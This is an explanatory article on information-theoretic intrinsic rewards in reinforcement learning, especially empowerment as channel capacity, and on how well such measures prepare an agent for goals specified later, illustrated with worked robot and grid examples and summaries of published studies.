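# Information-theoretic intrinsic motivation and performance on goals specified later

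## Preparing for a goal that has not yet been set

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a designer fixes the reward before the agent trains, but sometimes the agent can act before it has a task. A *later goal* is a goal or reward function that the agent receives only after it has prepared, and the *goal distribution* is the list of possible later goals with the probability of each. While it waits, the agent can use an *intrinsic reward*, which it computes from its own interaction with the world without being given a task. A well-known family of intrinsic rewards comes from information theory and measures how strongly the agent's actions determine the states that follow. Researchers hope that an agent with much influence over its future will do well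 whatever goal it receives.

In practice, an agent often has to start learning before its goal is settled. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error, and that an agent wastes a great deal of experience if it must gather more after every revision. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that give an agent external reward very rarely or never.

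How an agent should prepare before its goal is set depends on what it lacks. In the setting of Jin and colleagues, it lacks knowledge. It explores without reward, records where each action led, and must later compute a good course of action from that record alone. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that practise a repertoire of behaviours in advance. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, focus largely on position, or where an agent should go when it knows that a task is coming but not which one. An agent can be well prepared in one of these respects and badly in another, like a robot that has a perfect map of a building but can't carry out a request because it is locked in the cellar.

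### A building with three rooms

A robot starts in a hall with a door to the kitchen on the left and a door to the library on the right. Both doors lock behind it. The three rooms are the *states*, and in the hall the robot has three *actions*, which are left, right and wait. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and these probabilities may also depend on the time step. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. For the goal "be in the kitchen", it assigns 1 to the kitchen and 0 to the other rooms. At every step, starting with step 0 in the hall, the robot collects the reward of the room it is in.

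Reward that comes sooner usually counts for more. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 expresses this by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that goes left at once collects $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$ units of discounted reward from the kitchen.

The same sum looks different if one asks how the robot divides its future among the rooms. The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted share of future time that the policy spends in each state:

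$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P^{\pi}(s_t = s).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ is there to make the shares add up to 1. For "go left at once" the shares are 0.1 for the hall, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0 for the library. A robot that dawdles for one step and then goes left has 0.19, 0.81 and 0. One that tosses a coin between the doors has 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. As Eysenbach and colleagues write it, the discounted reward of a policy, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is just the reward averaged over these shares:

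$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t)\Big] = \sum_{s}\rho^{\pi}(s)\,r(s).$$

The kitchen goal is therefore worth 0.9 to the prompt robot, 0.81 to the dawdler and 0.45 to the coin-tosser. This formula is useful when goals arrive late because it separates the goal, which enters only through $r$, from the building and the robot's behaviour, which enter only through $\rho$. The robot can work out which occupancies it can achieve before anyone tells it $r$.

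### Influence in bits

Researchers quantify influence using communication theory. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) deals with a noisy line, where the symbol received may differ from the symbol sent. Researchers can apply this model to the robot by treating its action as the symbol sent, the room where it ends up as the symbol received, and the building as the line.

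The basic quantity is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable $X$, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2, and a certainty has 0. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once one knows $X$. *Mutual information* is the difference that this knowledge makes:

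$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

It is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it comes out the same in both directions. It depends on how often the sender uses each symbol. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence by taking the best case, the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution achieves:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

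Now the robot has four ways out of the hall: it can drive left, reverse left, drive right or reverse right, and each always gets it to the intended room. The action determines the room, so $H(Y\mid X) = 0$ and the mutual information equals the entropy of the room. With two rooms, that entropy is at most 1 bit, which the robot reaches by going left half the time. The capacity is therefore 1 bit, although a choice among four equally likely actions has an entropy of 2 bits. Adding more ways of going left would not increase the capacity. Shannon likewise observed that two symbols made indistinguishable by noise "act together like one symbol", and that the sender can divide the probability between them in any way without loss.

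For the second case take away reversing and add noise. The robot has two actions, and each leads to its own room with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1. Whichever action it takes, the uncertainty that remains about the room is

$$-(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The entropy of the room is again at most 1 bit, and using the two actions equally often achieves this maximum. The capacity is therefore $1 - 0.47$, or about 0.53 bits. This is a binary symmetric channel, which MacKay introduces in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* with the example of a disk drive that gets each bit wrong with some fixed probability.

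A robot that reaches the right room nine times in ten has a capacity of only 0.53 bits, because capacity measures how much its actions influence where it ends up, not how often it succeeds. Shannon illustrated the difference with a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and corrupts one in a hundred. The line delivers 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the noise is so high that the received symbols don't depend on the ones sent, half still arrive correctly by chance, but no information gets through. Similarly, a robot whose actions make no difference to where it ends up still reaches the intended room half the time, but its capacity is zero.

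Mutual information can also be far below capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any way of behaving in the hall could achieve. If the robot with the reliable doors goes left 99 times in 100 out of habit, the mutual information between its action and the room it ends up in is only about 0.08 bits. The capacity is still 1 bit, because the robot could go left and right equally often.

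### What it means to do well later

"Performs well on a later goal" can mean at least four things, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Given a distribution over goals, one can calculate the *average value* by finding the best the agent can do on each goal once it knows the goal, then averaging over goals. The order of the two steps matters. If the kitchen and the library are equally likely, the robot in the hall has an average value of 0.9, because it picks the door after it hears the request. If it had to pick first, the average would be 0.45. Ji and colleagues use a version of this criterion that averages over rewards drawn at random, with the agent choosing the best of the behaviours it has already practised. POWER, a measure of what a state is worth across many reward functions, is also an average of this type.

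When nobody can supply a goal distribution, exploration can be judged by its worst case. *Regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable reward, and worst-case regret is the largest shortfall over all the reward functions that might be specified. Jin and colleagues let an adversary pick the reward function after exploration has ended, and still require a policy close to the best. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024), the requirement is that after a stated number of exploration episodes, for any reward function in an agreed set, the agent's shortfall is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This requires no probabilities over goals, but the agreed set must limit the size of the rewards. Jin and colleagues keep every reward between 0 and 1, because without some such limit, multiplying the rewards by a thousand would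 also multiply the regret by a thousand.

Regret also needs a benchmark. If the benchmark is the best the robot could do from its current room, a robot that knows its building has no regret anywhere, even if it is locked in the library when it is ordered to the kitchen. This problem does not arise for Jin and colleagues, because every episode in their setting starts afresh, so exploration cannot permanently limit what the agent can reach. Where position matters, the benchmark must also include how well the agent could have done from other places where it might have waited.

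Agents can also differ in *speed of learning*. Two agents may both end up with a perfect policy, one after ten attempts and the other after ten thousand. Eysenbach and colleagues account for this by adding a penalty to the regret. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the distribution of states that the agent prepared and the one it adopts for the new reward. They acknowledge that the penalty is an idealisation that ignores how the agent collects data or updates its policy. *Control What You Can* (2019), about an agent that practises several tasks, lists learning as fast as possible and succeeding as often as possible as separate motives. Speed hardly matters for a robot that already knows its building, because it only has to look up the route.

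Finally, *attainment* is the probability that an agent reaches a goal it pursues. It suits goals that are either reached or not, as in *Control What You Can*, where the agent succeeds if it comes within a set distance of the target. Jin and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the highest probability of reaching a given state under any policy. In their five-state example, this probability is one in a million for one state. They set such states aside because, when rewards are bounded, a state that the agent can almost never reach has almost no effect on its expected reward. Attainment is a separate number for each goal, so comparing two states across several goals still requires averaging the numbers or taking the worst.

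That choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the robot must wait overnight before someone requests it in either the kitchen or the library. It can wait in an alcove whose only exit leads to the kitchen, or in the hall, from which its wheels, now badly worn, take it to the intended room with probability 0.6 and to the other room otherwise. The request is for the kitchen on nine mornings in ten. The robot scores 1 for reaching the right room and 0 for the wrong one, with no discounting. Regret for each goal is measured against the better of the two waiting places for that goal.

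| Waiting place | Attainment, kitchen | Attainment, library | Average value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcove | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hall | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The alcove is the best place to wait when the goal is the kitchen, and the hall scores 0.4 less. When the goal is the library, the hall is best with a score of 0.6, and the alcove scores 0. The alcove has the higher average value, but its worst-case regret is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the hall. If the share of kitchen mornings dropped below 0.6, the hall would have the higher average value too, but the regrets would stay the same because they don't depend on how often each goal occurs.

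### The objection

*Empowerment* is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later states. Mohamed and Rezende commend it as a "task-independent" measure. They explain that an agent maximising empowerment moves towards places from which it can reach as many different states as possible within its planning horizon, which is why some researchers have described empowerment as a measure of "preparedness".

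The objection begins from the same property. Written out in full, the mutual information between an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that follows is

$$I(A;S') = \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

The measure contains only probabilities of actions and states. It has no reward function or goal distribution, and maximising over $p(a)$ to get the capacity does not introduce one. If a broom cupboard replaced the kitchen and the probabilities stayed the same, the number of bits would not change. The simplest form of the objection is that the measure cannot separate influence that will be useful from influence that will not, because it has no term for goals. A switch that turns a lamp red or green gives a robot 1 bit, and so does a lever that opens or closes the only door out of the room. If every later goal lies beyond the door, only the lever is useful, but the measure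 gives both the same score.

Some related measures take goals into account. *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, uses the mutual information between goal states and the states that the agent controls. Capacity from actions to states ignores goals, which can affect where an agent chooses to spend the night. In the alcove, every action leads to the kitchen, so the capacity is exactly 0 bits. In the hall, even with worn wheels, it is about 0.03 bits. An agent that went by capacity alone would therefore wait in the hall, whether the kitchen accounted for one morning in ten or nine in ten.

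## What the surveys cover and how they sort the metrics

Empowerment is one of dozens of intrinsic rewards that researchers have built from information theory, and many of the others do not measure influence. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023) sort these rewards into three classes, which are surprise, novelty and skill learning. They consider only single agents that use neural networks to explore or learn skills. They exclude empowerment because they knew of no successful use of it for exploration in complex environments.

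### Surprise, novelty and skill learning

Surprise is about the rules of the environment. An agent in state $S$ takes action $A$ and arrives in state $S'$. If it does not yet know the rules, it can learn something about them from where it arrives. Aubret and colleagues express this as

$$I(S';\Phi_T\mid h,S,A),$$

the mutual information between the next state and the true rules $\Phi_T$, given the agent's history $h$, its state and its action. Written out, it is the average over transitions of

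$$\log p(s'\mid s,a,h,\phi_T)-\log p(s'\mid s,a,h).$$

The first term is high where someone who knew the rules could predict the outcome, and the second is low where the agent cannot predict it from its history alone. An agent that maximises the first minus the second looks for places that are "more deterministic than what it thinks they are".

Since no agent has the true rules to compare with, every practical method is an approximation. The one that takes the least computation drops the first term and rewards the agent for its own prediction errors. Pure noise then stays rewarding forever, because the agent never learns to predict it. Agents in a 3D environment, for example, stop to watch a source of random noise. The *intrinsic curiosity module* (ICM) reduces this problem by predicting only the features of the next state that help infer which action the agent took. This filters out noise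 unrelated to the agent's actions, but not noise that the actions cause.

A method called VIME stays closer to the definition. Its agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the environment, and its reward is the distance by which a new observation shifts that distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\Phi\mid h,s,a,s')\,\|\,p(\Phi\mid h)\big).$$

*Information gain* falls to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn, however noisy the environment is. But it takes a lot of computation, and Aubret and colleagues note that VIME, which uses it, has proved useful only in simple environments.

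Novelty depends on which states the agent has visited. Aubret and colleagues define it as $I(S;Z)=H(S)-H(S\mid Z)$, where $Z$ is a compact representation of the state that the agent learns. In practice, most methods focus on the first term, the *state entropy* $H(S)$, which is large when the agent spreads its visits evenly over many states. If there are few states, the agent can count its visits to each and receive a reward of $1/N(s)$ on its $N(s)$-th visit to state $s$. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so APT compresses them with a neural network and gives a higher reward the further a new image lies from its nearest neighbours among stored images.

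The line between surprise and novelty is not firm. The 2022 version of the survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas), put counting methods under surprise because each visit improves the agent's estimate of how often it sees each state. The 2023 version put them under novelty.

Skill learning uses the mutual information $I(G;u(\mathcal{T}))$ to measure the link between a label and what the agent does when it receives that label. Here $G$ is a goal or label that the agent assigns to itself, and $u(\mathcal{T})$ is some part of the resulting trajectory, usually a state. In the best-known method, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a second network predicts the label from the states, and the agent earns reward when the prediction is good.

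To compare surprise with novelty, Aubret and colleagues collected published scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an agent has to cross many rooms and pick up keys before it scores much. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels scored about 160 points after 200 million steps. Random network distillation (RND), in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed random network, with larger errors on unfamiliar images, scored 8,152 after 490 million. Never Give Up (NGU), which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime, scored 16,800 after 3.5 billion. The best score from imitating experts was 58,175. In *Pitfall!*, where rewards are even rarer, agents using the best intrinsic rewards scored zero on average.

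Aubret and colleagues use scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* because a high score means that the agent explored many rooms. The game has a single reward function that never changes, so these scores are weak evidence about performance on later goals. For example, APT scored 0.2 points in the game after 250 million steps, yet agents that had first explored with it learned tasks considerably faster in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of movement tasks for simulated bodies.

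### Four quantities and one lamp

*Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes an older typology by Oudeyer and Kaplan that uses broader classes. These include knowledge-based measures, which depend on how well the agent can model its environment, and competence-based measures, which depend on its abilities. Sorting the metrics more finely, by the quantity each one measures, helps with the question of later goals. The three quantities discussed so far are the dependence of later states on actions (empowerment and skill discovery), information about the world model (information gain), and the spread of visited states (state entropy).

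A fourth, *predictive information*, has no class of its own in the survey. It is the mutual information between the past and the future of the agent's sensor stream. In its simplest form it covers one step:

$$I(S_t;S_{t+1})=H(S_{t+1})-H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t).$$

Predictive information is high when a stream is varied yet predictable. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* is an attempt to use it by adding it to a task's reward.

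The four quantities are easy to confuse when described in words, so a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a robot watches a lamp that is either red or green at each step. The table gives each quantity in bits for four kinds of lamp.

| Lamp | Capacity from action to next colour | Information gain from the next look | Entropy of colours over time | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
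| Changes at random, as the robot knows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternates strictly, as the robot knows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys a known switch, which the robot sets at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stuck on one colour, which the robot has not yet seen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Capacity is highest for the lamp with the switch, information gain for the stuck lamp, and predictive information for the alternating one. Entropy is the same for the first three, so a lamp that changes at random scores as high as one that the robot controls. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes this as a fundamental problem with both novelty and prediction error, since noisy regions reliably produce both. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent rewarded for surprising observations keeps a random display switched on, although it already knows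 the probabilities and learns nothing from watching. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) states formally why information gain avoids this problem: it equals the expected surprise of the next state minus the part that learning cannot remove.

Information gain has a limitation too, because a robot that already knows its building gains no information anywhere. The measure therefore gives it no reason to spend the night in the hall rather than the alcove.

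### One objective behind several of them

Some of these quantities have a common mathematical origin. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) start from the actual joint distribution $p(x,z)$ of the agent's sensory inputs $x$ and its *latent variables* $z$, and a target distribution $\tau(x,z)$ that the designer specifies. The latent variables are whatever the agent chooses or infers, such as its actions or its beliefs about the environment. The agent has to bring the actual distribution as close as possible to the target, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

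If one splits the actual distribution into $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)$ and the target into $\tau(z)\,\tau(x\mid z)$, the divergence falls into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\tau(x\mid z)-\log p(x)\big].$$

The first part penalizes latent variables that differ from their target. The second is at most $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information between the agent's inputs and its latent variables, and equals it when $\tau(x\mid z)$ matches how the inputs actually depend on the latent variables. An agent that makes the whole divergence small therefore tends to make this mutual information large.

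The agent's behavior depends on what $z$ stands for. If $z$ is the agent's actions, the agent seeks inputs that depend on those actions, which is a form of empowerment. If $z$ is a set of skill labels, the same formula leads to skill discovery. If $z$ is the unknown parameters of the environment, the agent seeks inputs that reveal them, which is information gain.

A designer can also use the target to encode a goal they already know, by giving desirable inputs a high probability under $\tau$. The agent then pursues those inputs, so ordinary reward fits into the same scheme. For a goal specified later, however, the target would have to reflect what the agent may be asked to do and how probable each request is. None of the three intrinsic rewards includes this information.

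Other authors have found other common origins for the measures. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) brings predictive information and empowerment into the formal framework of active inference, a theory in which agents act to keep their observations in line with their expectations. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats active inference and empowerment as ways of maximising entropy under constraints. These derivations explain why the measures resemble one another, but they don't show which one prepares an agent best, because that would require testing the measures on goals.

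In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, a primer on utility measures, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) examine why flocks, ant colonies and brains so often operate near a *critical point*, the boundary between order and disorder, where a small disturbance can spread through the whole system. They apply predictive information, empowerment and active inference to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours, which they treat as an agent interacting with its surroundings. All three measure an informational benefit but not the energy needed to obtain it. Chen and Prokopenko therefore also consider *thermodynamic efficiency*, the predictability a system gains divided by the work required to gain it, and find that this ratio peaks at the critical point.

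The omission matters for a robot because a choice between two rooms is worth 1 bit whether or not the robot has to drain its battery to make it. Chen and Prokopenko also separate purely intrinsic measures from hybrid ones, which include an external target or preference. However, hybrid measures include that target or preference from the start, and Chen and Prokopenko's subject is self-organisation rather than tasks that arrive later.

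### Comparisons on recorded behaviour

Because training an agent on every candidate reward is slow, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded the behaviour of existing agents in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* and calculated afterwards how each agent would have scored on those rewards. They used three Atari games (*Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*) and Minecraft, where the task was to collect wood. The seven agents were one that did nothing, one that acted at random, one trained on the task reward alone, and RND and ICM agents, each with and without the task reward. In Minecraft they used only five, leaving out both ICM agents. The recordings totalled 2.1 billion time steps.

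Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness so they could count how often each image followed each action. They used these counts to compute state entropy (which they call input entropy), information gain and empowerment. They also measured similarity to human players by dividing the number of distinct images that both the agent and the humans had encountered by the number that either had encountered. The correlations across the 26 combinations of agent and environment were as follows.

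| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Task reward correlated with human similarity at 0.67, less strongly than entropy and information gain did. Entropy and information gain were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.95, while empowerment seemed to measure something different.

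Empowerment comes last in both columns. Matusch and colleagues distinguish having many options from using them, and they measured how much the agents used their options. Their metric, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between the actions an agent took and the images that followed, rather than channel capacity. It therefore depends on the agent's habits as well as its situation. In *Breakout* the random agent had the most effective empowerment, since almost any action moves the paddle. None of the agents was trained to maximise empowerment, so the correlations do not show how such an agent would have performed.

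The results for *Montezuma's Revenge* fit the objection that empowerment ignores goals. ICM without the task reward had the highest empowerment of the seven agents, 0.26, but earned essentially no reward. RND with the task reward earned by far the most, but its empowerment, 0.14, was close to the random agent's 0.13. Matusch and colleagues explain that many actions in this game change the image in ways unrelated to the task. The correlation between empowerment and reward in this game, calculated from their published values, is about zero, or about −0.3 without the agent that did nothing, which scored zero on both. Neither figure is reliable with so few agents, and Matusch and colleagues treat the results for single games as exploratory.

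*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan et al., 2025) made a similar comparison using adults, children and artificial agents, who all played Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Empowerment did better in this study. Only empowerment and entropy correlated consistently with how far people got in exploring the game, and information gain did not. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off while empowerment kept rising, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety matters more early in exploration and control more later. This is again a correlation, so players who get further may simply acquire more options on the way.

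In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment, by having simulated agents pursue them in many artificially generated environments. They judged the agents on how many states they discovered, how accurate a model they built and how evenly they visited the states. The ranking of the rewards varied with the environment and the criterion, but a combination of novelty and information gain came close to the best on every criterion. It also came close to the best when the agents had to collect external rewards.

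### Transfer to later tasks

Aubret and colleagues argue that learning skills helps an agent with later tasks. An agent that has learned to go to the far right of a room can reuse that skill when the reward moves, whereas an agent that has learned only a route to the old location has to start over. They conclude that surprise and novelty are best regarded as aids to skill learning, in which novelty provides a good representation of the environment and surprise indicates which skill to practise next. Another survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), claims more broadly that learning skills through empowerment lets agents adapt rapidly to new tasks.

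The survey by Aubret and colleagues gives limited evidence for its argument. Two methods, LESSON and NOR, produced skills that worked in several mazes with similar states, but both needed external rewards at locations spread evenly over the maze to learn when to use each skill. Aubret and colleagues found no widely used test for methods like DIAYN, which start from a fixed set of labels. They report that skills learned this way tend to stay near the starting point and that agents have trouble carrying out several in a row.

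*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It builds 24 intrinsic rewards into the same learning system, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains policies on experience imagined with that model. The paper groups the rewards into curiosity, entropy and competency, with empowerment and skill discovery under competency. After each agent has explored under its intrinsic reward, the paper measures how well it performs a task without practice (*zero-shot*) and how much it improves with limited practice (*few-shot*).

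Curiosity was the strongest family overall. On 25 movement tasks in which the agent sensed its own joints, many intrinsic rewards led to zero-shot performance as good as that of an agent trained on the task. In Craftax, a fast version of Crafter that the agent saw as images, the best agent reached only 51% of the trained agent's score, and many entropy and competency rewards were no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that the competency rewards suffer because they rely on approximate estimates of mutual information, which work poorly on images. With 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, an agent that had explored with NGU scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

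An agent that performs well zero-shot does not necessarily learn quickly afterward. When Keller and colleagues increased policy training inside the frozen model from 5,000 to 50,000 updates in Craftax, zero-shot scores rose, but the agents then improved less with practice in the real environment.

The competency family may also have performed poorly because of the study's design. Before the few-shot practice, Keller and colleagues kept the agent's world model and stored experience but replaced the parts that choose its actions in a task. This isolates the value of the experience, as they intended, but it means the test cannot measure the value of practised skills. They acknowledge that planning with learned skills might give an advantage and leave it to future work. The study also doesn't test whether the agent puts itself in a useful position before a task, since every attempt begins from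 the environment's own starting state. It is therefore good evidence that curiosity helps an agent acquire knowledge for later tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether empowerment helps an agent be in a good position when a goal is specified.

### Where the goal distribution appears

Aubret and colleagues use the phrase "goal distribution" in their survey as the heading for methods like DIAYN. There it means the probabilities with which the agent assigns itself labels or goals during training, not the probabilities of later tasks. Designers usually make the training probabilities uniform.

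Some methods do change these probabilities as they go. *Skew-Fit* makes the agent practise rarely visited states more often than it would if it drew goals at random from its past visits. If a state accounts for a share $p$ of past visits, the agent picks it as a goal with a probability proportional to $p^{1+\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is negative. If a robot has made 90% of its visits to the kitchen and 10% to the library, it would practise reaching the kitchen 75% of the time with $\alpha=-0.5$ and 50% of the time with $\alpha=-1$. The purpose is to cover the states more evenly, so even if 90% of later requests were for the kitchen, equal practice would still spend half the robot's time on the library.

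Wider coverage seems to help with distant goals. In mazes where a simulated four-legged "ant" had to reach the furthest point, the methods that proposed diverse goals for themselves (DisTop, OMEGA and HESS) succeeded nearly every time. Methods that did not do this succeeded in roughly 40% to 80% of attempts, even though they trained on tasks at varied distances. However, the settings differed between papers, and each figure measures success on a single goal.

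Aubret and colleagues note that an agent can also use external rewards to decide which goals to practise. This comes closest to a goal distribution as meant here, but the agent must already be receiving those rewards. Matusch and colleagues have no distribution to vary because each of their environments has one predefined task, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Keller and colleagues use many tasks from standard benchmarks but do not ask how often each would arise. They also found that no single intrinsic reward was best across environments, kinds of sensing and ways of representing the world, so a different mix of later tasks could change which reward performs best.

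## Empowerment as first defined

In its original form, empowerment is an exact number that one can work out by hand for a small enough world. Matusch and colleagues measured how much agents used the options they had, and Keller and colleagues relied on approximations, so neither team tested the original form.

Empowerment comes from *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), in which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv looked for a single measure of how good a situation is that would suit any organism or robot. They noticed that people seek money, chimpanzees gain from high status, and Othello players try to keep many moves available. Each of these gives more choice later. They suggest that an agent that doesn't know what to do should look for situations like these, and sum this up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

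### Counting futures

Suppose an agent in a world with state $r$ carries out $n$ actions in a row without looking at the results, and then reads its sensors once. The sequence of actions $a^n$ is the symbol sent, and the sensor reading $s$ is the symbol received. The agent's *n-step empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r)=\max_{p(a^n)}\sum_{a^n,\,s}p(a^n)\,p(s\mid a^n,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a^n,r)}{\sum_{b^n}p(b^n)\,p(s\mid b^n,r)}.$$

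The sum over $b^n$ covers the same sequences and gives the overall probability of the reading $s$. The formula uses sensor readings because Klyubin and colleagues count only influence that the agent can perceive. An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if its sensors can't distinguish between their effects.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that when every sequence has a single certain outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. For example, a robot on a grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and has a sensor that detects which cell it is in. If it drives into a wall, it stays where it is. With $n=2$ it has 25 sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. In the open it can reach 13 cells, namely its own, the four next to it and eight that are two moves away. In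 a corner it can reach 6, and at the closed end of a narrow corridor only 3.

| Starting cell | Reachable cells | Mutual information, all 25 sequences equally likely | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.54 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.11 bits | 2.58 bits |
| End of corridor | 3 | 1.08 bits | 1.58 bits |

In this simple world, empowerment is directly related to performance on later goals. Suppose someone will send the robot to a cell, with every cell on the map equally likely, and give it two steps to get there. Its chance of arriving in time is the number of cells it can reach in two steps divided by the number on the map, so the most empowered cell is the best place to wait. This depends on the goals being equally likely. If every request were for the end of the corridor, the robot should wait there, even though it is one of the least empowered cells on the map.

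### Why capacity, and how to compute it

Mutual information is easier to compute than capacity, but it requires choosing how often the agent uses each sequence. If all sequences are equally likely, the mutual information at the end of the corridor is well below capacity, because most moves there run into walls. The table shows that 17 of the 25 sequences leave the robot where it started, 7 take it one cell along and only one takes it two.

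The gap between capacity and the mutual information under equal probabilities can be much larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, as it is for the robot that goes left 99 times in 100, but the capacity is 1 bit. In another example, an agent has two actions that lead to different places, one of which is a trap it can never leave. Over five steps it has 32 possible action sequences, and most end in the trap. If all the sequences are equally likely, the agent seems to have effectively 1.14 outcomes to choose from (2 raised to the number of bits), whereas capacity correctly gives 2.

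If outcomes are uncertain, counting cells no longer works, and one has to find the best probabilities for the sequences. The standard method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Give every sequence the same probability $p(a)$.
2. Work out how likely each reading is overall: $p(s)=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s\mid a)$.
3. For each sequence, measure how far its own outcomes differ from that overall distribution: $d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$.
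4. The current estimate of empowerment is $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$. Stop if it has changed by less than a chosen threshold since the last round.
5. Otherwise multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$, rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

At the end of the corridor, the three cells start with overall probabilities of 17/25, 7/25 and 1/25. A sequence that ends where it started has $d=\log_2(25/17)\approx 0.56$, one that ends a cell along has 1.84, and the one that ends two cells along has 4.64. Step 5 therefore multiplies their probabilities by 25/17, 25/7 and 25. After rescaling, each of the 17 sequences that end where they started has a probability of 1/51, each of the 7 that end a cell along has 1/21, and the last has 1/3. The three cells are now equally likely, every $d(a)$ equals $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and further rounds change nothing. With noise, the algorithm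 usually needs more rounds. The starting probabilities must all be above zero, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero.

The algorithm has to go through every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of length 5 and nearly 10 million of length 10. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut by Anthony and colleagues, which keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and then extends them from where they end. Later researchers turned to neural networks, also to avoid going through every sequence.

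### Noise, horizon and sensors

If the robot skids on one attempt in five and ends up in a random cell among those it could have reached, its empowerment drops from 3.70 to 2.35 bits on the open floor, from 2.58 to 1.55 in the corner, and from 1.58 to 0.89 at the end of the corridor. The order of the three places stays the same because the floor is equally slippery everywhere. If the robot instead skids half the time on the open floor and never in the corridor, its empowerment on the open floor is 1.05 bits, less than the 1.58 bits at the end of the corridor.

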